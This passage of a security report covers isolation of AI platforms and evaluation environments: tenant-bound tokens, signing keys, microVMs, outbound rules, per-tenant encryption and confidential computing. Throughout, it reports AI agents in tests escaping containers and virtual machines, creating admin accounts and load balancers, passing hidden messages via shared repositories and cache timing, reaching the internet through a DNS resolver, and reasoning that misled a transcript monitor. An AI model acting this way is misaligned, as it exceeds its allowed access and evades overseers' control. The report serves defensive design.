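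The mistaken belief that the test was offline also weakened the other possible layers of protection, which makes it a common-cause failure. In an offline test, it seems safe to leave the scope out of the prompt, switch off the model's safeguards and read only some of the transcripts later. All of those decisions became dangerous because the machine was online. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment has no internet access. Prompts must also state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim about the environment can be false.

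The mistake persisted partly because responsibility was split. Irregular built the environment and Anthropic supplied the model and the prompt, so each could assume that the other had dealt with internet access. Anthropic had spent the spring tightening its own security, including blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, but it concedes that this work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Irregular plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers.

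The Opus 4.7 attack, the OpenAI case at Irregular and one of Google's three cases happened because a fictional target had the same name as a real one. Checking the names once is not enough, because someone can register a matching domain afterward, and Irregular now proposes checking continuously. Better names would not have prevented the other three Anthropic incidents.

In three of the four Anthropic incidents, the model left the exercise after it could not reach or break into its target. The research model's target had shut down, and Opus 4.6 had disabled its own target. Anthropic later replayed the research model's run and gave the model an approved way to stop. When the offer came just after the target disappeared, the model gave up within four steps every time. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that every task is solvable.

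Leftover access rights caused the Microsoft breach, and leftover credentials appeared in one of AISI's cases. Deleting test applications and tokens when a test ends would remove both. A separate identity system for testing would stop such rights from reaching the corporate environment.

Switched-off safeguards are harder to fix, because the purpose of these tests is to measure what a model can do without them. Anthropic found that its usual filters against cyberattacks would have blocked its first three incidents, but also the exercises, because the instructions triggered them. Anthropic has instead built a monitor that looks for attempts to leave the test environment, blocks them and alerts a person.

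A monitor has to judge a model's actions without relying on the model's explanation. One of Anthropic's existing monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the internet as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%.

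## How can a stolen credential be confined to one tenant?

Most of the intruders described so far had a working credential that they had stolen, forged or found in a file. A platform can't prevent every theft, but it can limit where a stolen credential works and for how long. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives detailed advice on how to do this. It was partly a response to the tokens that Storm-0558 forged.

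### A tenant check in every service

On a typical hosting platform, the gateway checks the login token, and the services behind it trust the customer identity it passes on. The platform can instead send a signed statement of the tenant with the request along the whole route. After verifying the login, the gateway asks the issuer for a new token that names the user, the tenant and the next service. Each service verifies the signature and checks that the tenant named in the token owns the requested data. Galluzzo and Regenscheid also want services to reject any token whose audience is missing or wrong, and to raise an alert.

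With these checks, an intruder who can connect to an internal service still can't use it to get other customers' data. SAP's file shares, for example, required no login, but with such checks they would have refused Wiz's researchers.

The checks also let operators reduce the permissions of the model server's service account, which on many platforms can read every tenant's files. The server can exchange a tenant's token for a storage credential that covers only that tenant's files. A thief who copies this credential gets one tenant's data, whereas the shared credential in the earlier calculation exposed all 1,000 tenants. An intruder who takes over the server can still collect the token of each tenant whose request passes through it, so the damage grows the longer they stay.

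Every service needs code to check tokens, and some work runs without a logged-in user. A training job may run for days after the customer's token expires, so the platform has to give the job its own credential for that tenant.

If even one service skips the comparison, a token from one tenant can work in another, as happened with an old directory interface in the Entra ID flaw of 2025. Microsoft wants its services to check tokens with one shared library instead of code written by each team, as part of the Secure Future Initiative, the security programme it began after Storm-0558. TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report* put the share of Entra ID tokens checked by standard libraries at 73% in September 2024. Microsoft reported 90% in April 2025 and more than 94% that November. These percentages are shares of tokens, so an interface that handles few requests barely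 affects them. Mollema found the Entra ID flaw between the last two reports.

### Separate signing keys, held in hardware

If one key signs tokens for every tenant, whoever steals it can forge tokens for any tenant. An issuer can instead use a different key for each tenant or group of tenants, and services then accept each key only for the tenants it covers.

Galluzzo and Regenscheid would require issuers to limit each key to the smallest reasonable group. They recommend replacing a key that covers several tenants at least every 30 days, and a single-tenant key at least every three months. At those intervals, one shared key needs about 12 replacements a year, while 1,000 single-tenant keys need about 4,000, so an issuer with that many keys has to automate the process. Łaskawiec (2026), in *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis*, compared the draft with Keycloak, an open-source identity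 server, and found that Keycloak still listed automatic replacement of signing keys as future work.

Separate keys help only if services enforce the separation. Microsoft already had different keys for consumers and organisations in 2023, but its enterprise mail service accepted both kinds.

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that keeps a signing key inside and signs tokens on request, so an intruder who copies a server's disk or memory doesn't get the key. The draft requires these modules for the government's most sensitive systems. For moderately sensitive systems, it also allows confidential computing, which costs less or runs faster but has a larger attack surface.

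An intruder who controls the signing service can still use the hardware to sign forged tokens, but has to keep that access to get each new one, and the operator can log every request. A copied key, by contrast, works from anywhere until services stop accepting it.

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) describes how the company moved its consumer and enterprise signing keys into hardware and automated their replacement. It then moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, and by November 2025 it had moved about 95% of the machines that sign for Entra ID. Charlie Bell, then Microsoft's security chief, said these changes help against the methods the company suspects Storm-0558 used, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025). Microsoft never established how the group got the key, so it can't be sure that the changes block the method the group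 actually used.

### Short lifetimes and revocation

A stolen token stops working when it expires, even if nobody has noticed the theft. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend that access tokens last no more than an hour and that providers let customers adjust the limit.

Short token lifetimes increase the load on the issuer and make its outages more damaging. If 1,000 programs each use one token at a time, the issuer makes 1,000 tokens a day when they last 24 hours and 144,000 when they last 10 minutes. If the issuer fails for 15 minutes, every 10-minute token expires before service returns, and the whole platform stops. Only about 1% of 24-hour tokens would expire in that time.

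Revocation lets an operator withdraw a token early, but a service that checks signatures on its own doesn't find out. Galluzzo and Regenscheid consider it extremely complicated, and perhaps technically impossible, to cut off all of one user's access tokens in such a system. There are several partial solutions:

- The issuer can refuse to renew a token. The thief keeps access until the current token expires.
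- The issuer can publish a list of withdrawn tokens. A service that downloads it every five minutes may accept a withdrawn token for up to five minutes.
- Services can ask the issuer about every request. Revocation then takes effect at once, but each request has to wait for the issuer, and the method works poorly between organisations.

All of these depend on someone noticing the theft, and Context.ai didn't notice until the month after it blocked its intruder. Expiry works even if nobody notices, but a thief who also has the refresh token can use it to get new access tokens until someone revokes it.

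### Tokens tied to the client's own key

Services normally accept a token from anyone who presents it. Two internet standards tie a token to a key that the client keeps, so a copied token is useless without that key.

RFC 8705, published in 2020, ties a token to the client's certificate. The client proves its identity with the certificate when it connects to the issuer, which puts the certificate's fingerprint into the token. A service accepts the token only over a connection made with the same certificate, which requires the matching private key.

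RFC 9449, published in 2023, ties a token to a client's private key without using certificates. The client signs a statement for each request with that key. The statement contains the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The service checks that the signing key matches the one identified in the token, and it can reject a statement it has already received.

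Either method protects tokens that leak through a log, a support case or a stolen database. At Hugging Face, the agents used a machine's temporary credentials from servers at outside hosting companies, which such a check would have prevented. But an operator who stores the private key next to the token gains little, because a thief will take both.

Certificates are awkward on large platforms, where a load balancer often ends the encrypted connection before the request reaches the service. The service then has to trust the load balancer's report of which certificate the client used. Signed statements pass through load balancers, but client software has to support them and services have to check an extra signature on every request. An intruder running code in the client could also prepare statements in advance and use them later. The service can prevent this by requiring each statement to include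 a value the service has just issued.

A simpler check accepts a token only from known network addresses. This may not separate tenants on a shared platform, because customers' code and the provider's own programs can send traffic from the same address.

### One stolen token under each defence

Suppose a thief copies a token at a random moment before it expires and needs 30 minutes to start using it. A token that lasts 24 hours will still be valid 98% of the time, and the thief will have 11.5 hours of use on average. A one-hour token will be valid half the time. A 10-minute token will always have expired at least 20 minutes earlier. A token tied to the client's key fails whenever the thief tries it without that key, even if it lasts 24 hours.

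The 30-minute assumption favors the defender. A thief whose software needs only one minute could use the 10-minute token 90% of the time, for about four minutes on average. That can be enough, since the Drift intruders exported Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. The thief still couldn't use the token tied to a key.

If the attacker controls the machine that renews the token, however, they can collect a new token whenever the old one expires. They can also sign requests with the machine's private key, even if hardware prevents anyone from copying it. Access lasts until the operator notices. Suppose the operator notices after three hours, disconnects the machine, and tells the issuer to stop renewing its tokens.

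| Token | Thief with only a copy, who needs 30 minutes | Attacker who controls the machine for three hours |
|---|---|---|
| Valid for 24 hours | Usually succeeds | Keeps access for up to 24 hours after the machine is offline |
| Valid for 10 minutes | Fails | Keeps access for up to 10 minutes afterwards |
| Valid for 24 hours, tied to a key in hardware | Fails | Loses access when the machine goes offline |

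The last row assumes that services require a fresh value in each signed statement, or that the attacker didn't prepare signed statements in advance. In the other two rows, the attacker copies the newest token just before losing access to the machine.

Only narrower permissions, not these tokens, limit what the attacker does during the three hours. On an AI platform, the machine may be running a customer's code from the start. Galluzzo and Regenscheid don't try to cover compromised machines comprehensively in their draft.

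### Identities issued to programs at run time

A program needs a credential to get its first token from the issuer. Developers often use a stored secret, which can leak from code, settings or a secret store and may still work years later.

The open standard SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) removes the need for a stored secret. An agent runs on each machine, and a central server first verifies the machine, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider. When a program asks for an identity, the agent inspects the running process for attributes such as its container image and Kubernetes namespace. If these match an entry that an administrator registered, the program receives a short-lived, automatically renewed certificate or token containing its name. Cloud providers offer similar features, such as Microsoft's managed identities.

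Someone who steals the source code or an old backup then finds no key in it. Programs can also check one another's certificates directly, so an internal service no longer has to trust everyone on its network.

The operator has to run the identity server and keep the register of programs accurate. Microsoft warns that older applications may need modernising before they can use managed identities. Some databases and outside services accept only passwords, so a few stored secrets usually remain.

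The method identifies a program but not who controls it. If a customer's code runs inside the platform's own training program, the agent will give it the platform's identity. The platform should therefore run each tenant's code as a separate program, with an identity that can access only that tenant's data. An intruder who takes over the whole machine may be able to collect the identities of every program on it, which is a reason not to put several tenants on the same machine.

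Run-time identities can also have excessive rights. The storage driver's tokens at Hugging Face let the agents create pods anywhere in the cluster, even though the tokens were never stored secrets.

### Conditions against the confused deputy

When one of AWS's own services makes a request to a storage bucket, AWS attaches the names of the account and resource the service is acting for. The bucket's owner can add a condition that refuses the request unless both names match those in the policy. An owner can instead name a whole organisation, which is easier to maintain but less strict.

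Roles used by outside suppliers need a different condition. Suppose a monitoring company enters each customer's AWS account through a role that the customer creates. A dishonest customer could give the company the name of another customer's role and receive that customer's data. To prevent this, the company assigns each customer an external ID and presents it whenever it requests access for that customer. The victim's role requires the victim's ID, so AWS refuses a request with the dishonest customer's ID.

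The external ID doesn't help if an intruder takes over the supplier, because the supplier has every customer's ID. A similar condition would therefore not have stopped the Drift thefts.

Sometimes the deputy has to check who owns the resource. Google's library for Vertex AI did not do this until April 2026. AWS lets a program state which account it expects to own a bucket.

These conditions add almost no overhead, but customers have to add them to each policy, and a policy without one still works. They also distinguish only between the cloud provider's customers. AWS treats an AI company that keeps all its tenants in one account as a single customer, so the company has to separate the tenants itself. It can do this by passing each tenant's signed token to the service that acts for them, as the hotel software does with its agents' sessions.

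### Test environments need their own identity system

The defences so far apply to live systems, but Midnight Blizzard entered Microsoft through a forgotten test tenant. Microsoft (2026) now recommends a separate Entra ID tenant for some kinds of testing, including developing tools with broad rights over a whole directory. A separate tenant has its own administrators and audit logs, so a mistake there shouldn't directly affect the live one.

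Many companies let developers enter a separate test tenant as guests with their work accounts. Microsoft's *Resource isolation with multiple tenants* points out that this separates resources but not identities. Someone who steals a developer's work account can also enter the test tenant, and deleting the account removes access to both tenants. Full separation requires local accounts with their own credentials and no collaboration between the tenants.

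Guest accounts mainly expose the test tenant to problems in the live one. Midnight Blizzard moved the other way, from a test tenant to the corporate one, through a test application that still had rights there. Microsoft now advises companies not to use applications in a live tenant if they are defined in a test tenant. It also warns that intruders can learn about live systems from test systems, so companies should monitor both.

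Administrators need similar separation. Microsoft's *Best practices for all isolation architectures* recommends that nobody have permanent administrator rights in an isolated tenant, and that administrators instead request the rights when they need them, with approval and a time limit. For critical live tenants, Microsoft (2026) suggests separate devices as well as separate accounts.

A separate tenant still relies on the same issuer. The Entra ID flaw crossed between tenants however their owners had configured them, so a test tenant would have been exposed too. A company that issues its own tokens can go further by giving its test environment a separate issuer and signing key that live services don't accept. Someone who steals the test key then can't forge a token for the live system.

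Every extra tenant adds a directory to monitor and secure, and often more licences. Microsoft therefore recommends a single tenant where that meets the company's needs, and says Azure can separate development from live systems within it. That is reasonable for ordinary software, but tests that run hostile code or let AI agents carry out attacks probably justify a separate tenant.

Companies also have to find their existing test tenants. Any employee can create a tenant unless the company limits who may do so, and Microsoft notes that the creator becomes the new tenant's Global Administrator by default. Microsoft suggests checking billing records for unknown tenants.

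Microsoft's own clean-up shows how many unused tenants and applications can accumulate. Its *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) counted 5.75 million inactive tenants and 730,000 unused applications removed. The number of tenants removed reached 6.3 million by April 2025, and by November Microsoft had retired another 560,000. It had also created a separate group of tenants with strict access controls for testing, development and demonstrations. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) puts the number of unused applications removed at 1.4 million.

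Removing unused tenants doesn't necessarily remove the credentials that connect those still in use. Microsoft tracks the share of credentials isolated within their own boundary, which rose from about 94% in April 2025 to 98.7% in July 2026. Even the small remaining share could matter, because Midnight Blizzard needed only one application. These reports don't give the total number of credentials, but if there were a million, about 13,000 would still cross a boundary.

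Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put the work at the equivalent of 35,000 full-time engineers. Its *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) listed 28 objectives, five of them nearing completion. By July 2026, three had reached their target and three more were close, according to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026). A smaller company can copy the parts that take the least work, such as deleting unused applications and requiring a second proof of identity in test tenants.

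### Do short-lived credentials only move trust to the issuer?

When short-lived tokens replace stored secrets, one system can create a credential for any program on the platform. One reasonable objection is that this replaces many small risks with one large one.

In the earlier calculation, 1,000 programs with separate secrets exposed an average of one tenant a year. If short-lived tokens removed that risk but an intruder who took over the issuer could reach all 1,000 tenants, a 0.1% yearly chance of takeover would give the same average. With a higher chance, the platform would be worse off than with separate secrets.

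This comparison overstates the risk that short-lived tokens add. The control plane that creates and replaces stored secrets can usually create new ones for any tenant, so an intruder who takes it over already has that power. Short-lived tokens, however, require the issuer to be always online and reachable from every program.

An issuer is also easier to defend than 1,000 programs because its operator can keep its keys in hardware and limit its administrators to a few people, but the operator has to take those steps. A company that runs its own identity server and never replaces the signing key may be safer with a managed server, even though it then depends on the provider's security.

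A compromised issuer is harder to detect. Galluzzo said in Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era* that a stolen signing key makes attacks much harder to detect and deal with, because the forged tokens look legitimate. Storm-0558's forged tokens passed Microsoft's checks for weeks.

A service can catch such forgeries by asking the issuer whether it has a record of the token. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe a version in which the client receives only a reference, which the service uses to fetch the token directly from the issuer. A thief with a copied key could still sign a token, but the issuer would have no record of it. Every check adds a request to the issuer, so operators may want to reserve this method for their most sensitive services. Microsoft aims to check identity tokens against stored records, and it reported high coverage for critical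 tokens in November 2025.

The service can also authenticate the user itself, for example with a hardware security key registered with it, and rely on the issuer only for information such as the user's role. An attacker then can't log in with a forged token alone. Galluzzo and Regenscheid expect few services to adopt this because it is inconvenient for users.

An intruder who controls the issuer, not just a copy of its key, can create the records along with the tokens, so checking the records would not expose the fraudulent tokens. A barrier that doesn't depend on identity could still hold, as the address restriction on Hugging Face's main database did.

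## What do further layers of defence add, and how independent are they?

An intruder who controls the token issuer can pass every boundary that relies on tokens. A platform therefore needs barriers that work regardless of the identity an intruder presents, such as virtual machines, outbound network rules and encryption in hardware. Each counts as a separate layer only if it still works after a fault that defeats another. That often depends on which machine enforces a rule and who can change it.

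### A small virtual machine for each workload

Containers share the host machine's kernel, so their isolation is only as strong as that kernel. OpenAI reports that on 19 July 2026 its agents used a publicly known Linux flaw to escape a package-server container and take full control of the host. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Green (2026) criticises the company for rebuilding that server two weeks earlier without fixing a kernel flaw that was already weeks old.

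A microVM is a virtual machine with most of the simulated hardware removed, so it starts fast enough for each job to have its own. Each microVM runs its own small kernel, and code that takes over this kernel must still break the virtual machine monitor, the program that runs the microVM, to reach the host. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a microVM sandbox for coding agents, lists AWS Lambda and Fargate and the agent platforms E2B and Vercel Sandbox as users of the microVM system Firecracker.

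Google's gVisor is a compromise between a container and a virtual machine. It puts a second kernel, running as an ordinary program, between the container and the host's kernel. *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of AI agents in healthcare, found that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection and made sequential file reads take 20% to 40% longer. Users would hardly notice these delays, because the agents spent 500 to 3,000 milliseconds waiting for each model reply.

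Start-up time is the usual objection to microVMs. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) measured start-up times of 0.57 seconds for an ordinary Docker container, 0.68 for gVisor, 1.9 for Kata Containers (which wrap each container in a light virtual machine) and 2.4 for Firecracker. But that paper promotes a rival system, and *Tracekit Box* (2026) puts Firecracker's boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. The longer figure may include more of the software setup inside the microVM.

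Even the longer delay hardly matters for a training job that lasts an hour, but it would account for most of the time taken by a one-second request. Operators can avoid most of this delay by restoring a microVM from a saved snapshot. *Nanvix* (2026) reports that its operating system starts about 100 times faster than Firecracker booting Linux from scratch, but only about as fast as Firecracker restored from a snapshot.

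MicroVMs also protect tenants from being slowed down by their neighbours. In *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025), one program ran for 80 minutes while up to seven neighbours made heavy demands on memory. The program slowed down in an ordinary container and under gVisor, because the neighbours competed for the same locks in the host's kernel, but it didn't slow down in a Firecracker microVM. The microVM avoided this competition because it had already claimed its memory from the host and managed it internally.

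The virtual machine monitor can have flaws too. When OpenAI set its own agents to attack its research environment in autumn 2026, they escaped from virtual machines, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. They also passed messages between machines by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. A separate kernel doesn't close that channel, because the machines share a processor.

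### Outbound traffic refused by default

A network that blocks outbound traffic by default lets a workload connect only to destinations on an approved list. An intruder who breaks into the workload can't fetch tools, send out data or attack other systems unless the destination is on the list.

The rule limiting outbound connections has to run where the workload can't change it. If it runs inside the sandbox, an intruder who takes over the sandbox can switch it off. If it runs on the host, it still works after a sandbox takeover, but a flaw that lets the intruder escape the virtual machine defeats both layers. A gateway on separate equipment still works after such an escape. A similar case occurred on 9 July, when one of OpenAI's agents took over the virtual machine around its container and the outbound controls still blocked its direct connections.

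Sandboxes can also run without a general network connection. *Tracekit Box* uses a Firecracker feature that lets the host give the microVM only a few chosen channels. The host decides on each outbound path and signs a record of it. Because the agent can't reach the signer, it can't alter the record afterwards.

An approved list limits where a workload may connect but not what it may send there. At Hugging Face, the compromised workers collected their instructions from a dataset on Hugging Face's own site, which they would be expected to contact. Similarly, a list that approves a popular code-hosting site approves every account on it, including an intruder's.

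Operators also tend to overlook connections that they regard as basic infrastructure. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model was trying to identify the writer of a blog post from clues. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that the model could not reach search engines, but that the DNS resolver, which looks up internet addresses, forwarded queries to the internet. The model used those queries to question a public chatbot.

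OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then blocked the route in two independent layers, either of which would have been enough. It also restricted lookups to approved domains and record types.

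### Supporting services that can't become exits

The resolver and the package server failed in the same way. Every sandbox could contact both services, and each service had its own route to the internet. Operators can't simply remove such services, since most code needs packages and name resolution.

Operators can separate fetching packages from serving them. One machine with internet access downloads approved packages on a schedule and copies them to a store without internet access. Sandboxes can read from the store but not write to it, so they can't leave messages or replace packages. An intruder who takes over the store then gains only a read-only copy of the packages, with no route to the internet. The drawback is that a developer who needs a new package has to wait for the next copy.

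Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the sandboxed agents' access to a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary". That may be too strong for training runs where models learn to install software, but a hacking exercise could have come with its packages already installed.

Running a separate copy of the service for each group of tenants limits the damage further. After the July incident, OpenAI disabled 311 package repositories that its agents had used as message boards and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Agents in different runs could find one another on those message boards only because all the runs shared a server.

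### A separate key for each tenant

A storage system can encrypt each file with its own data key, then encrypt that data key with the tenant's master key, which stays in a key management service. To read a file, the model server sends the encrypted data key to the service, which checks the server's permission and returns the decrypted data key.

Encrypting a tenant's data protects copied disks and backups. It also lets the operator make every remaining copy useless by deleting the master key, including leftovers like the files that Zhang and colleagues' system failed to delete. The encryption takes little compute. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), one processor core on the test server could encrypt almost 14 gigabytes a second. The main overhead is the extra requests to the key service and the work of managing the keys.

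Whether per-tenant encryption keys add a layer of defence depends on how the key service checks permission. If the model server's account may read every tenant's files and use every tenant's key, anyone who steals that account's credential can read and decrypt all the files, so encryption and storage permissions count as one layer. If the key service instead requires a short-lived token for the particular tenant, the server's credential alone can't decrypt anything. A customer can also keep the master key in an account that the platform doesn't administer and withdraw the platform's access in an emergency.

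An attacker who takes over the token issuer gets past both versions. The customer's own account helps only if its key service recognises the customer's logins and not just the platform's tokens.

### Confidential computing

Encryption on disk no longer protects data once the model server loads it. Confidential computing protects data in use by encrypting a virtual machine's memory with keys that the host and the hypervisor never have.

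When such a machine starts, the processor records a fingerprint of the software it loaded and signs it with a key built into the chip, a process called attestation. A key service can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, compare the fingerprint with an approved list, and release the tenant's key only if both checks pass. A server that has been altered, or that an intruder started, gets no key. On recent NVIDIA systems, the protection also covers the GPU and its connections.

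Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai, compared runs with the protection on and off, on one server with eight of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs:

| Workload | Loss of speed with confidential computing |
|---|---|
| Answering questions, one GPU, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Answering questions, four to eight GPUs, tuned software | 1.5% to about 3% |
| Answering questions, one GPU, software as shipped | About 35% to 39% |
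| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

The calculations run at full speed, and the delay comes from communication. A GPU receives its work as many small commands, and encryption raises the time to send each one from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. In a test that imitated a language model, producing each fragment of text took 181 commands, and the protected GPU was 2.41 times slower. When the software recorded all the commands and replayed them as one, the slowdown fell to 4%. Training doesn't benefit in the same way, because eight GPUs constantly exchange results over encrypted links.

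The results for older hardware are similar. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found a performance loss of 4% to 8% on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, and less for larger batches. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) found that confidential machines start about as fast as ordinary ones. However, platforms that often swap one customer's model for another's may slow down more. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites work by Martinez Ibarra and colleagues in which swapping was slower with the protection on.

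All these figures measure the overhead of the guarantee, on the assumption that it holds. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's first processors with this kind of protection. Anyone with that secret could sign a report that makes outdated or altered software look approved. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, also lists two 2026 attacks that insert a device between the processor and its memory. Those need physical access to the server, which a cloud customer doesn't have but a data-centre employee might.

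Attestation is itself an identity control. It relies on a signing key and on services that trust that key's signatures, so theft of the key would resemble the 2023 Microsoft breach. A model server inside a confidential machine will also still decrypt and return a tenant's files to anyone with that tenant's token. If one confidential machine serves fifty tenants, the hardware separates them from the provider but not from one another.

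### What the published frameworks ask for

Wiz published its PEACH framework in 2022, after it and other researchers had found a series of cross-tenant flaws in cloud services. A provider using PEACH starts with the interfaces that customers can reach, judges how complex and therefore error-prone each one is, and examines the boundary behind it. The provider checks privilege, encryption, authentication, connectivity and hygiene, which give the framework its name. For example, each tenant should have its own encryption key, and machines should refuse connections from one another by default.

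Hygiene means removing secrets, logs and tools that an intruder could use after getting in. It is the part of PEACH that deals most directly with lateral movement. A log store at SAP that exposed its own AWS keys would have failed this check regardless of the network rules.

The *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) of the US standards institute NIST covers any organisation's systems. Under it, being on an internal network earns no trust, and each session needs a new access decision. This would have made the internal services at Replicate or SAP check who was calling. But every service then depends on a central policy engine for these decisions, and NIST warns that an administrator who can change the engine's rules may be able to undermine it.

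NIST's work on AI mostly adapts existing controls. A concept paper from August 2025 proposed tailored selections from NIST's general control catalogue for situations such as using a generative model, running one agent or running several. A preliminary draft from December 2025 does something similar for the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. Both help an organisation decide which controls to consider, but it still has to work out which of them could fail together.

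The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, covers 18 areas in its AI controls. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026), written for companies that run AI platforms, calls for an independent assessment at least once a year and after significant changes. Under the guidelines, these companies should prioritise the security of model serving and isolation between tenants. They must also plan repairs for any problems the assessors find and check that the repairs work.

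PEACH is the most useful of these for a provider designing a service, and the Alliance's controls are the most useful for a customer who wants outside evidence. How much either helps to identify shared faults depends on the assessor. A checklist that records a virtual machine, a firewall and an encryption key as three satisfied controls will show three layers even when one account manages them all.

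### OpenAI's redesign

In its immediate response on 20 July, OpenAI required microVMs for all the research workloads that had run in containers. It blocked all their outbound traffic at first, then removed the package server from that environment. It also deleted private links to the cache through which workloads read web pages, and blocked the creation of internet-facing load balancers, which direct traffic to servers.

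The permanent design, published in August, assumes that an intruder may take over a workload, a service or a whole machine. Code that OpenAI considers risky must run in a virtual machine. Two separate sets of network controls restrict it, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster's infrastructure. High-risk workloads must not reach the internet directly or through another service, and workloads must not change their own network boundaries.

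OpenAI listed all of this under "Changes made", but it described some rules as in force and other work as still in progress. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI said it had defined requirements and "started implementing" them. Many workloads for its Astra models remained paused until they met the new standard. On 26 August, OpenAI wrote that it had built more network controls but was still implementing the stronger sandboxes.

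| Measure | Position in August 2026 | What happened by late October |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines for risky code | Required, with workloads still moving over | OpenAI's own agents escaped some, and it fixed the flaws |
| Two layers of network control | Built, with approved destinations still being narrowed | A model got out through the DNS resolver, and OpenAI blocked that route in two layers |
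| No direct or indirect internet for high-risk work | Enforced, except for a cached web service | Extended to all frontier training |
| Safer supporting services | Package server removed, others being isolated or replaced | Saved web pages took the place of live ones |
| Regular automated attacks on its own defences | In development | OpenAI reserved computing power for continuous testing |
| Tools to halt tests across the company | In development | An expected automatic stop failed on 20 September |

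The cached web service was the weakest point in the August plan. In May, agents had used its predecessor to create a repository on Hugging Face and run a relay application there, so it had passed on more than requests to read pages. OpenAI kept the service for high-risk work but limited it to saved content, and allowed other research to fetch live pages case by case.

OpenAI had ended live internet access for frontier training before the September escape, and its agents were browsing an "offline world" of saved pages. The company paused frontier training after the escape and resumed on 1 October. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, it said its attacking agents had found no internet route they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. That does not rule out routes that are difficult or conspicuous. The environment is also not physically disconnected, because staff need connections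 to run and watch the experiments.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists the agents' findings, which include new paths to the internet, escapes from hardened virtual machines and communication between isolated tasks. It is reassuring that testing found all three before training resumed, but they cast some doubt on the August design, which OpenAI had already described as safe against a single compromise.

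### Which layers fail together?

The matrix below describes a hypothetical platform with all of these defences. Each tenant has its own confidential microVM and key, and separate equipment enforces the outbound rules. "Holds" means the layer would still restrain the intruder after the failure on the left.

| What fails | MicroVM | Outbound rules | Tenant's own key | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
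| Kernel inside one tenant's microVM | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Virtual machine monitor | Falls | Holds | Holds for stored data | Holds |
| A shared service that sandboxes may contact | Holds | Falls if the service has internet access | Holds unless the service can use the keys | Holds |
| Credential with rights over every tenant's data | Bypassed | Holds only against a thief inside a sandbox | Falls | Bypassed |
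| Cloud administrator's credential | Falls | Falls | Usually falls | Holds if someone else controls the release of keys |
| Processor's attestation key | Holds | Holds | Falls if attestation alone releases the key | Falls |

A technical flaw usually defeats one layer of defence at a time, but stolen credentials defeat several. A stolen cloud administrator's credential can defeat nearly all of them, because the same management service creates the virtual machines, sets the network rules and grants the use of keys. Three or four layers then protect no better than a single layer would.

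At OpenAI on 19 July, agents that had become administrators of a research cluster took tokens for the company's secret store, identity service and software build system. They used these credentials to create public load balancers, which may have exposed part of the internal network to the internet. The agents didn't have to break through the network boundary because the credentials let them change it.

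Two layers can also share a configuration. If OpenAI's sandbox controls and cluster controls both took their approved destinations from one list, a wrong entry would let traffic through both. The same applies if one team writes both sets of rules and forgets the same service in each. It helps if the layers refuse traffic for different reasons. For example, one can check the destination's name while the other allows no route to outside addresses.

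The formula for common-cause failures shows how much splitting the administrator's powers reduces the risk of a breach. With three layers that each fail 5% of the time and one administrator credential with a 1% chance of theft, the chance of a breach was 1.01%. Suppose instead that one credential controls two of the layers and a separate one, also with a 1% chance of theft, controls the third. An intruder then has to defeat both groups. The first group fails with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0025, or about 1.2%, and the second with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 6%. Both fail about 0.07% of the time, roughly a fourteenth of the original risk.

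Splitting control between two administrators adds no hardware, but it slows changes and requires another person on call. The split fails if both administrators keep their credentials in the same secret store or can reset each other's accounts. Controls set above the cluster, in an account that no workload or ordinary administrator can enter, are harder to undo by accident.

### When is dedicated hardware worth its price?

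Operators have a serious argument against further separation. GPUs are scarce, and Noor and colleagues describe how reserving whole ones for single services leaves capacity unused. Suppose a GPU costs $3 an hour. If one tenant keeps it busy 20% of the time, each useful hour costs $15, but sharing it among enough tenants to keep it busy 80% of the time cuts that to $3.75. A company that isolates its customers more strictly may lose them to one that charges a quarter as much.

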